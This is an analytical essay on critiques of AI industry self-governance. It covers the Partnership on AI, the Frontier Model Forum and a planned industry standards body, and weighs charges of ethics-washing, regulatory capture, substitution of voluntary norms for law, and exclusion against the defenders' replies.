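# Critiques of AI Industry Self-Governance: Ethics-Washing, Regulatory Capture and the Substitution of Voluntary Norms for Law

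## The industry bodies and the four charges against them

Self-governance in the AI industry means that companies set rules for their own conduct, and sometimes police them, without a legal duty to do so. A company can publish a safety policy or sign a pledge at a summit. Rivals can also jointly found an organisation with staff, a budget and standards to write. The largest developers have founded two well-known organisations of this kind, the Partnership on AI in 2016 and the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In 2026 three companies began planning another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The industry uses "frontier" to describe general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

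Scholars and civil-society groups object that AI industry bodies make companies look responsible, delay binding law, and let the companies being regulated decide whom and what the rules cover. Defenders answer that companies can agree on norms faster than legislatures can pass laws, that companies know things about their models that governments do not, and that lawmakers often turn working norms into statutes later. Much of the dispute depends on what these bodies are and what powers they have.

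### Three bodies

Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 and brought in nonprofits and academics. It is a charity under US law, funded by companies and philanthropic foundations, and has more than 140 partner organisations in 17 countries. One group of ten new partners included the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, the Montreal research institute Mila, a company that does training work for model developers, and South Korea's AI safety institute, which represents the Korean government. The Partnership brings its partners together and publishes guidance, but they face no penalty for disregarding it.

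The Frontier Model Forum is a much smaller body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's *Membership* page listed only those six in mid-2025. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations. Member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives make up the operating board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists four workstreams: AI and biology, AI and cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. They do not include discrimination, copyright or jobs, which concern many of the industry's critics.

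The founders also promised to set up an advisory board within months, with members from diverse backgrounds, to provide outside advice. They made this promise in *Our purpose*, the Frontier Model Forum's founding announcement. A 2024 version of the Forum's *Our mission* still described a global advisory board as a future plan, and the 2026 version mentions only the operating board.

The Frontier Model Forum mostly produces documents. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults) and thresholds for dangerous biological capability. It also lists five comments to US government bodies and one appearance before a House subcommittee, in June 2026. None of these is a rule backed by a sanction. The members' firmest commitment to one another is probably an agreement they signed in March 2025.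 The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page says it covers sharing information about flaws in models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is still a plan. It began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led body to vet frontier models before release. The body would also slow the industry if needed, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis had written that the funding would need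 to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", since testing at scale takes expensive staff and computing power.

Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the companies intended a launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) recounted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had wanted a federal role, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Authority would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The Chinese financial journalist 李 added in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that it would also specify how companies should keep the voluntary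 promises they have already made. The working group had not decided who could join, or whether the Authority would run tests itself or leave them to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some.

By late 2026 no industry body could fine an AI company or stop it from releasing a model. The Partnership and the Forum have no such powers. According to the most recent detailed reports, from late September, the Authority did not yet exist and its founders had not said how it would enforce anything. The Forum asks its members to show that they have safety reviews which may delay or suspend a release, but each member runs its own review and decides what to do about the result.

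### From promise to law

Rules for companies differ in who writes them, whether they are voluntary, and what happens to companies that break them. People on both sides of the argument tend to blur these differences, partly by calling all such rules "standards".

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make, and a company that breaks one usually risks little beyond its reputation. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

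An industry standard is a written specification that many companies agree to follow. One successful example is the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic published it, and the industry group that now maintains it, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), passed 300 members in less than a year. Nobody needs to enforce such a standard, because a developer who departs from it ends up with a product that does not connect to others. Safety standards are different, because a company that skips a biosecurity test ships a product that works just as well and arrives sooner, and if something goes wrong, the harm falls largely on other people. The success of technical standards is therefore a poor guide to whether companies will keep to voluntary safety standards.

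A self-regulatory organisation, or SRO, is an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, in some sectors under a government agency. FINRA is the usual example. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the AI industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator of this type. Two months later the companies were still using FINRA as their model, but their plan no longer included a supervising agency.

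A law binds companies whether or not they agree to it, and public authorities enforce it. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators can fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches. Even a strict bill binds no one until it is enacted. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs, along with a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. All of these were still proposals in November 2026.

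### Four charges

Critics make at least four complaints about the industry's bodies, often together. Each complaint leads to different predictions, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

**Ethics-washing** is the charge that companies present themselves as guardians of ethics or safety without acting to match. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum came close to making this charge when discussing the new Authority. This person doubted that founding such organisations solves the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes set one up to answer public worry. If the charge is true, members should behave much the same after joining, the guidance should mostly describe what they already do, and a member who falls short should face no consequences. If it is false, some members should accept setbacks they would otherwise have avoided,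 such as holding back a finished model or publishing an embarrassing test result.

It is hard to show that a company took a step it "would otherwise have avoided", because it may delay a model for its own reasons and credit the Forum afterwards. The Forum's members also exchange warnings about threats largely out of public view, so an outsider would see about the same thing whether that exchange was excellent or nearly empty. A lack of visible results is therefore weak evidence that the Forum has no effect.

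**Substitution** is the charge that voluntary norms take the place of binding law by delaying, weakening or preventing it. The scholar Ben Wagner made an influential version of this argument about ethics frameworks in 2018. The evidence for this charge has to come from governments. If substitution is happening, we would expect officials to cite a voluntary scheme as their reason for not legislating, companies to point to it when they oppose a bill, and bills to stall or shrink after the scheme appears. It would count against the charge if lawmakers legislated regardless or made the voluntary norms compulsory.

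The Standards Authority shows how awkward the test is to apply. Its founders first sought a federal role, and by 李's account the draft order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg also advised President Trump against the standards body itself. If that order of events is right, the public option failed first, so the private one cannot have caused the failure. But the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government would step in any further. That is an official reason for waiting, and it is what one would expect if the substitution charge is right. The FRONTIER Act may offer a cleaner test if its opponents start to argue that the Authority makes the Act unnecessary.

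**Regulatory capture** is the charge that public rule-making comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. When the Forum was new, Mark Fagan, who lectures on public policy at Harvard, explained how this could happen. He said in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) that companies know how they built a model and what they trained it on, and that "Regulators will always be behind." Lawmakers therefore have to rely on the companies they mean to regulate. Fagan did not blame the companies for this, and held policymakers responsible for resisting undue influence.

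If capture has occurred, public rules should follow the industry's proposals where its interests diverge from the public's, and provisions that companies dislike should disappear between the draft and final text. If it has not, some rules that the industry fought should survive intact. Researchers can check part of this by comparing what the Forum requested in its comments to government agencies with what the agencies later wrote. A match would not prove capture, because an agency might adopt the Forum's definition of red-teaming simply because it is a good definition. A match would be stronger evidence if the industry's wording were also cheaper for the industry and independent experts had advised something else.

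**Exclusion** is the charge that a few companies decide who belongs and what counts as frontier. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs in September 2026 of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but "the dispute is over who writes them, who gets to participate," according to a blog post quoted in The Straits Times. Cohere competes with those labs, which is a reason to check the claim but not to dismiss it.

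The charge of exclusion would be supported if incumbents wrote the entry criteria, capable rivals were kept out, and the cost of meeting the standards fell most heavily on firms that had no vote on them. Evidence against it would include public and neutral criteria, the admission of qualified applicants, and real votes for people from outside the founding companies. The Frontier Model Forum does publish its membership definition of a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer some months behind the leaders can therefore still qualify, and the Forum says it set the threshold generously on purpose. But the members set it themselves, and because it rises with the leaders' progress, it will move further out of reach for any developer that falls more than about a year behind.

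In the Authority's case, exclusion could help a company or hurt it. 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open models (those whose weights anyone can download) would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though the standards might reach them later if their models became capable enough. A company could benefit from avoiding a costly test, then be at a disadvantage a year later when it has to pass one it had no say in. Gomez's complaint is closer to the second situation.

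A body can be guilty of one charge but not another. The Partnership on AI is hard to accuse of exclusion, since it has about 140 partners, including a government institute, but its guidance could still fail to change how companies behave. The Standards Authority might have the opposite problem, with demanding tests that three companies wrote to suit themselves. Substitution and capture partly conflict, because a voluntary scheme that keeps all law away leaves no public rule to capture. But an industry could do both in turn, by holding off legislation for some years and then supplying the text when it comes.

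## The argument that ethics takes the place of law, and the replies

The charge that ethics takes the place of law predates the Frontier Model Forum and was first made about ethics codes. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, described technology policymakers who agreed on the need to act but not on what to do. A government that could not or would not pass a law could endorse ethical principles instead, which looked like a policy and gave some structure to companies' existing self-regulation. Wagner called this the "easy" or "soft" option. On this account governments share the blame, because a company's code can replace a law only if officials accept it as a substitute.

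### Rights that nobody can claim

Wagner's corporate example is a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, which the panelist blamed on the British government. Wagner concluded that a framework for going beyond the law can also become an opportunity to ignore it. The example relies on one employee's remarks, however, and is not quite a case of ethics replacing law. Britain already had a data protection law, and the talk of ethics drew attention away from a breach of it but did not stop anyone from legislating.

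Wagner's other example, from Brussels, fits the charge better. In 2018 the European Commission announced AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so Wagner asked why the Commission did not just call for applying it to digital technology. The Commission also planned to borrow principles from its advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, whose list added sustainability and left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights. A partial answer to Wagner is that the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states, and guidelines could extend its values to companies it does not bind, although a statute could do the same and courts could enforce it.

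Wagner called the result "potential fundamental rights". If a company violates one, the victim has no legal recourse. The Commission threatened stricter rules but didn't say what would trigger them or what they would contain. Wagner concluded that companies would have to violate the potential rights often and publicly before the Commission made them law, which perversely gave anyone who wanted that outcome a reason to violate them.

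Wagner did not want to abolish ethical frameworks. The chapter separates "thin" ones from "thick" ones and sets six minimum conditions for taking a framework seriously:

1. It involves all relevant stakeholders from outside, early and regularly.
2. It provides for independent external oversight, which need not be public.
3. Its decision-making is transparent, so that outsiders can see the reasons for each decision.
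4. It has a stable list of standards that are not arbitrary, and a plausible justification for choosing some values and rights over others.
5. It does not substitute ethics for fundamental rights or human rights.
6. It states clearly how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

None of the six items on the list is a penalty, so a company could consult widely, accept an outside overseer, publish its reasons and be frank about the law, and still break its word without consequence. The list is therefore more useful for identifying weak frameworks than for confirming that a framework is strong.

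Wagner also noted that the EU had taken a much tougher line on profiling in its General Data Protection Regulation. Because the same institutions had already produced binding law on data, a preference for the easier option can't fully explain why they were now producing non-binding ethical norms for AI.

### The red lines in Brussels

Wagner credited the word "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, an internet law scholar who spoke at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger spread it the following year, after serving on the expert group that wrote the Commission's guidelines. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) defined it as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation, which is the same as the substitution charge. A company that ignores its own principles but never resists a law is ethics-washing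 in the ordinary sense, but not in Metzinger's.

The meaning of "ethics-shopping" has also changed. The European Group on Ethics used it in 2018 to mean moving AI work to regions with lower ethical standards. Later writers use it to mean choosing the least demanding set of principles.

In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta used interviews to reconstruct what happened inside the expert group. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies and three more from lobby groups, while four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft red lines, meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their proposed red lines were research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members then had the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable"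 removed, and the final text instead referred to "concerns" and "tensions" for companies to weigh. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, rather than industry members, prompted the removal of a section on long-term risks, such as machines developing consciousness, by threatening to withdraw over it.

The best evidence of delay is that the group, which also had to recommend how the EU should regulate AI, stopped discussing regulation in November 2018 because of fears that the guidelines would be late. For some months, work on ethics replaced work on law.

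In the longer term, however, the guidelines did not prevent legislation. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police, and requires that people know when they are talking to a machine. Three of the four subjects that industry members had talked down from prohibitions to concerns thus became subject to binding rules in some form. The fourth, autonomous weapons, is not covered because the Act exempts military uses. The guidelines kept attention on these subjects but gave up the prohibitions, which lawmakers then had to restore.

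### Who pays for the criticism

Metzinger wanted universities to take the debate "out of the hands of the industry", according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager who now heads the Signal Foundation, thought the industry already largely controlled the universities. Whittaker's *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) argued that the celebrated advances in AI came less from scientific breakthroughs than from data and computing power that a few firms control. Academics who want to study modern AI depend on those firms, which therefore influence what researchers find out about AI and about the business behind it. Whittaker compared this to the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished people who dissented.

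According to this version of the argument, research would lean towards questions that companies are willing to pay for even if every ethics officer were sincere. In some cases, companies have acted more directly. Google fired the AI researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 after Gebru complained in an internal letter about resistance to publishing a paper, and Apple forbade its in-house philosopher, Joshua Cohen, to appear in public. These cases show that companies can silence their own employees, but showing something similar about academics in general would require comparing the conclusions of researchers with and without industry money. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) raised the problem at a leading academic conference on fairness in AI and called for more open dissent there. Since the conference published the paper, its capture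 by industry is presumably incomplete.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, extended the argument to governments. In *Artificial Power*, the institute's survey of the field, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) wrote that the vast majority of AI safety efforts had been voluntary and led by industry. They pointed to the British and American government safety institutes, which developed testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and the data firm Scale AI. This cooperation is weak evidence of capture, because a government institute that refused to work with developers would have trouble testing their unreleased models.

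SB 813, a 2025 California proposal, is more worrying because, according to AI Now, it would let companies certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate to protect themselves from civil suits. A voluntary standard would then not only delay new law but also take away a remedy that injured people already have.

The AI Now Institute has not softened its position since. According to the institute, its fellow Aya Ibrahim warned in November 2026 that tech companies facing a new Congress would go to great lengths to improve their reputations and avoid accountability.

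### Safety tests as an argument against law

By the mid-2020s, companies were talking less about ethics and more about safety. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argued that technical safety work can serve the purpose that ethics codes served before. They borrowed a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing software. A "mechanism of avoidance" reduces the burden of an existing law, as when a company encrypts personal data and then argues that privacy law no longer covers it. A "mechanism of change" influences future law. Yew and Judge classed safety evaluations, which test what a model can do and how dangerous it is, as mechanisms of change.

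Some critics describe a loop. A company promises to add certain safeguards if a model reaches some dangerous capability. The promise depends on evaluations to detect that capability, so the company presents them as rigorous. But when a legislature considers binding rules, companies call the science of evaluation "nascent" and ask for more research first. Companies fund some of that research themselves, including through the AI Safety Fund, to which Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI contribute. The research makes the evaluations more credible, which makes the voluntary promises more credible too, and the promises then seem sufficient.

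The two descriptions of evaluations are compatible, because a test can be good enough for a company that may revise it next month but too crude for a statute that may last ten years. But a law can require developers to run tests, publish the results and report accidents without specifying which tests to use.

Yew and Judge want readers to consider that an evaluation might both catch a dangerous model and help persuade a regulator to hold back. They do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people. This is fair, but it makes their thesis hard to refute, since almost any precaution a company takes before a law is passed could serve as an argument against the law. Most of their evidence is also about what companies told governments, and much less is about what governments then did. In one example that does cover the outcome, Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out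 of the AI Act, and the final Act partially exempts it. But many others had asked for the same thing, including open-source developers with no frontier models to protect.

### Ethics bashing, and why motive matters less than it seems

Some critics turned against ethics itself. The human rights lawyer Philip Alston joked at a 2018 conference about wanting to "strangle ethics". In *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, Tafani dismissed work on algorithmic fairness and on aligning AI with human values as "a tool of distraction to avoid legal regulation". Bietti (2020) called this tendency "ethics bashing" and argued against it in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*.

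In a longer version, published in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), Bietti argued that critics make three mistakes. First, they treat ethics and law as separate and ask which should govern AI, although people who write and interpret laws make moral judgements all the time. Second, they confuse moral reasoning with the self-interested politics of corporate ethics boards, when calling such a board a sham is itself a moral argument. Third, they set ethics against social justice, although a serious ethics cannot leave out inequality.

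Bietti defends moral philosophy but thinks that most corporate ethics work achieves little, because the company pays for it and sets its limits. She grants that self-regulation can be welcome where a public agency would be ineffective and the industry's own rules would bring real improvements. By her account, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after George Floyd's death, not because of its internal ethics process. She also worries about ethics work that is sincere and useful. Facebook's Oversight Board, for example, may judge disputed posts fairly, but it draws attention away from the algorithms that choose what users see, and people may stop imagining stronger remedies.

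Christoph Lütge gave the bluntest reply to doubts about companies' motives. He ran an AI ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich that Facebook had endowed with $7.5 million, a gift that Metzinger had said nobody believed was sincere. Lütge told Times Higher Education that people may doubt a company's motives, but "what counts for ethics is the outcome". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the logic is sound, since a company that tests whether its model can help with bioweapons has still done the test even if its only aim was to prevent legislation in Congress.

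However, the outcome has to include the effect on the law. If the test keeps Congress from legislating for five years, the protection that a statute would have given must be counted against the test's benefits. Motive also helps predict whether a company will keep a norm, because a company that adopted one to avoid a law has less reason to keep it once the threat of a law has passed. AI Now thinks this has already happened. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and within fifteen months he was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision.

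### Too early to legislate, and too hard for outsiders

Defenders of voluntary norms often argue that a law written too soon will lock in bad rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 about a California bill that the immaturity of AI evaluation was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Demis Hassabis made a similar point in the essay that first proposed the Standards Authority. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that he asked for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous".

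Some lawmakers define powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them, and the researcher Sara Hooker has examined how developers might get around such a threshold by spreading the training across many machines. An industry body could fix a rule like that at its next meeting, while a legislature could need years.

Amodei's word "prescriptively", however, limits his objection to laws that dictate methods in detail, which leaves room for laws that require disclosure or incident reports. Delay also has drawbacks. Yew and Judge cite work by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who compared calls for "evidence-based" AI policy to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' habit of asking for more proof. Voluntary rules can also become hard to change. If three companies write the first testing standard, auditors will train on it, and lawmakers will later find it easier to copy than to replace.

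The argument from knowledge is that only developers understand their systems well enough to write sensible rules. Some critics accept part of this. Magnus Rattray, who directs the data science institute at the University of Manchester, shared Metzinger's worries about ethics-washing but found it "quite difficult to envisage" a national AI institute that did not work with business, because companies hold so much of the data. The digital rights campaigner Javier Ruiz considered the argument an excuse. In his view, much of the debate on data ethics amounts to saying that the subject is too complex for regulation.

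If Whittaker is right, the knowledge gap comes partly from the industry's concentration, and governments could narrow it by hiring experts and demanding access. They could build on the established field of risk assessment, which Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, has pointed to for its rigorous standards and methods. Technical knowledge also cannot settle how much risk other people ought to bear, even if a developer knows better than anyone how its model fails a test.

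Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, offered what is probably a better defence of private standards. Gadinis argued that companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing more than a regulator under White House control. A president who controls the regulator can use it to reward friends, which is a good reason to keep standards away from politicians. But the same argument for independence applies to companies. The Standards Authority, as its founders planned it in September 2026, would be independent of the White House but not of the companies.

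### A first draft of law, or a replacement for it

Perhaps the most hopeful defence is that voluntary norms prepare the way for law. Metzinger agreed to some extent. In the slides where he defined ethics-washing, he also called the EU guidelines an "excellent first step" and better than anything China or the United States had. Later events partly support this defence. The guidelines appeared in April 2019, the Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, and the AI Act followed four years later, with a preamble that recalls the guidelines' principles. But two months after the White Paper, Metzinger and his fellow ethicist Mark Coeckelbergh were complaining that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

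In the EU case, the Commission had told the same experts to recommend regulation next. Voluntary norms elsewhere often have no such second stage. In October 2026, the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it, with reservations, as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Metzinger saw a voluntary text as a step towards binding rules, whereas the path Londono describes ends in self-regulation. Anyone who defends a voluntary scheme as a step towards law should be able to say who will write that law and when.

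A good norm does not make law unnecessary. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued along these lines in September 2026 in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, which addresses how to make AI labs decide in the public interest. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, responded to a 2026 security incident involving an OpenAI model and the AI platform Hugging Face with a new voluntary safety alliance. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen made the case for law more strongly in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, saying that the incident should end "the illusion" that voluntary initiatives can substitute for government action.

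One incident cannot prove that much, since accidents also happen in heavily regulated industries. The better argument is that voluntary norms have limits even when they work. They bind only the companies that sign them, and those companies can leave when keeping the promise becomes expensive. They also give injured outsiders no way to seek redress. However good DeepMind's ethics team was, it could do little for the 1.6 million people in Wagner's example, while data protection law at least gave a regulator grounds for a ruling. Even so, the law did little for them. Britain's Information Commissioner found in 2017 that the hospital trust that supplied the data had broken the law, but settled for a signed undertaking to do better.

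## What the record of the three bodies shows

### The Partnership on AI and its critics from inside

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI in 2019 and left in October 2020. It joined hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights, and to speak up for the communities most at risk from AI. It already knew the limits of ethics guidelines. Its representative Fanny Hidvegi belonged to the European Commission's expert group, whose industry members had the "red lines" removed. Access Now said from the start that principles were only a first step towards binding rules.

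About a year later Access Now wrote to the Partnership's leaders that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" there. Access Now had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitude or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that allow mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership's publications could not be reconciled with that position.

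Access Now's complaint about influence matters more than its complaint about the ban, because a partnership that includes both Amazon, which sold facial recognition to police, and a group that wants to outlaw it will not agree on a ban, however sincere everyone is. Access Now also looked for changes in the companies' attitudes and found none. Its account fits the events of that summer. Within days of IBM's retreat from facial recognition in June 2020, Amazon and Microsoft, also founders of the Partnership, suspended or ruled out selling it to American police. The companies could evidently change course quickly, and public pressure seems to have persuaded them to do so when a year of discussion among partners had not.

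Rodrigo Ochigame had made a broader accusation in December 2019, in an essay for The Intercept called *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*. Ochigame had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, a Partnership member, and argued that technology companies promoted ethics, with help from universities, to avoid legally enforceable limits on their products. In Ochigame's account, companies are content with no law, accept laws that require technical adjustments, and fight any law that would ban a product.

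Ochigame's account of the Partnership itself is narrower and concerns software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. California was then planning to use such software in place of cash bail. Ochigame and some colleagues objected that the Partnership treated the software as a technical problem that better data could fix. Ochigame urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to quit the Partnership publicly, but the lab stayed.

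The Partnership's final report on the subject, in April 2019, was tougher than this suggests. It listed ten requirements that the tools largely failed to meet, and recommended that policymakers either avoid using them in decisions to jail people or find ways to meet the requirements. Ochigame could fairly reply that the second option is again a technical fix. Still, a body funded by technology companies had advised against using a technology. Its founders had little to lose from this advice, because the best-known tools of this kind came from other firms. Access Now saw no prospect of a similar recommendation on facial recognition, which the founders did sell.

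Public testimony from insiders is skewed toward criticism because satisfied partners rarely publish letters saying so. Access Now was one of about 100 partners. Its letter is good evidence that a committed human rights group spent a year inside the Partnership and saw no influence on the companies, but it can't establish that no other partner had influence, or what the companies would have done if the Partnership had never existed. Ochigame saw the Partnership from one member institution and through one dispute. The Partnership has gained partners since then, but that is weak evidence of influence, because a nonprofit might stay for the contacts, or because it would lose access by leaving and gain nothing.

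The Partnership's 2023 guidance on synthetic media is better evidence in its favour. It calls for companies to disclose when AI has generated an image, video or recording. OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC were among the first to sign up, and Google, Meta and Microsoft followed. Signatories agreed to report on how they apply the guidance, and the Partnership has published their case studies, including one from the dating app Bumble on its work against AI-generated profiles.

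This is more than Access Now saw in its year as a partner. But the companies are reporting on themselves, and a dating app has its own reasons to remove fake profiles. The guidance may have spread a practice that some signatories would have adopted anyway. This objection is weaker for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI that the Partnership launched in November 2020, because it lets outsiders look up accidents that companies would probably rather not draw attention to.

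### Who counts as frontier

The Frontier Model Forum's founding announcement required members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. It defined frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition would exclude nearly every company at any given time, including most of the founders. The Forum later adopted its more workable 12-month test.

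Member companies run the Forum, so they judge the applicants. Benchmarks can more or less show whether a model is capable enough, but there is no comparable test of whether a company's commitment to safety is strong enough, so members could use that criterion to reject a rival they dislike.

Legislators have mostly defined the frontier by computing power instead. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same figures as California.

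A fixed threshold covers more developers every year as computing gets cheaper, while the Forum's moving threshold tends to keep the group small. Neither measures danger very well. A compute threshold misses a small model that is unusually capable, which is why the European Commission can also designate models below its threshold. The two thresholds differ more in their consequences than in their definitions. A company that crosses the legal threshold takes on legal duties, while one that meets the Forum's definition gets a chance to help write the industry's advice.

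Every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to the Forum, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security. That count presumably leaves out Chinese labs. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Kimi K3 would probably pass the Forum's capability test. But the absence of Moonshot and xAI is evidence of exclusion only if they wanted to join, and there is no public sign that either ever applied.

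There is also a good reason to keep the membership small. The members warn one another about flaws in their models, including working methods for getting a chatbot to help with a pathogen. Terrorists could use those methods too, so each additional recipient adds some risk. Thomas (2026) applied similar reasoning to a future American regulator in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Its examiners would need security clearances for sensitive cyber and biological testing, which foreign nationals cannot get.

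This defence applies to sharing secrets, but the Forum also defines "frontier" and sends comments to government agencies, and neither activity requires anyone to handle dangerous information. The Forum could limit its vulnerability reports to a few trusted firms and still give academics and smaller developers a vote on its definitions. The advisory board it promised in 2023 would have been a first step towards including them.

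Besides its documents and the information-sharing agreement, the Forum has set up the AI Safety Fund, which began in 2023 with more than $10 million from member companies and philanthropists for outside research. A brief on biological risk thresholds shows outsiders what the members regard as good practice, but not whether any member has held back a model because of it.

### How the Standards Authority lost its supervisor

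The companies proposed a FINRA for AI shortly after the government had intervened over their models. In June 2026 the US imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these moves excessive, according to Claims Journal. In the same month Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance, and Google's adopted the FINRA structure. The companies therefore wanted a standards body at least partly to replace improvised orders with predictable rules, and not only to head off a statute.

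In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a body under federal oversight, with a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models are frontier-class. Labs would at first share those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States.

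This scheme was voluntary but included a plan to make it law, which critics of self-governance often find missing. But Hassabis did not say who would decide whether the tests worked well enough to be made compulsory, and a company that dislikes a compulsory test has an incentive to say it needs more work.

Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Its funding and the SEC's exact role were still unclear.

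By September the three companies were negotiating among themselves. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they had started before 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. After the draft executive order stalled, they went ahead without the government. The September plan kept Hassabis's idea of standards for testing before release, but it had no supervisor, so nobody could require companies to pass the tests.

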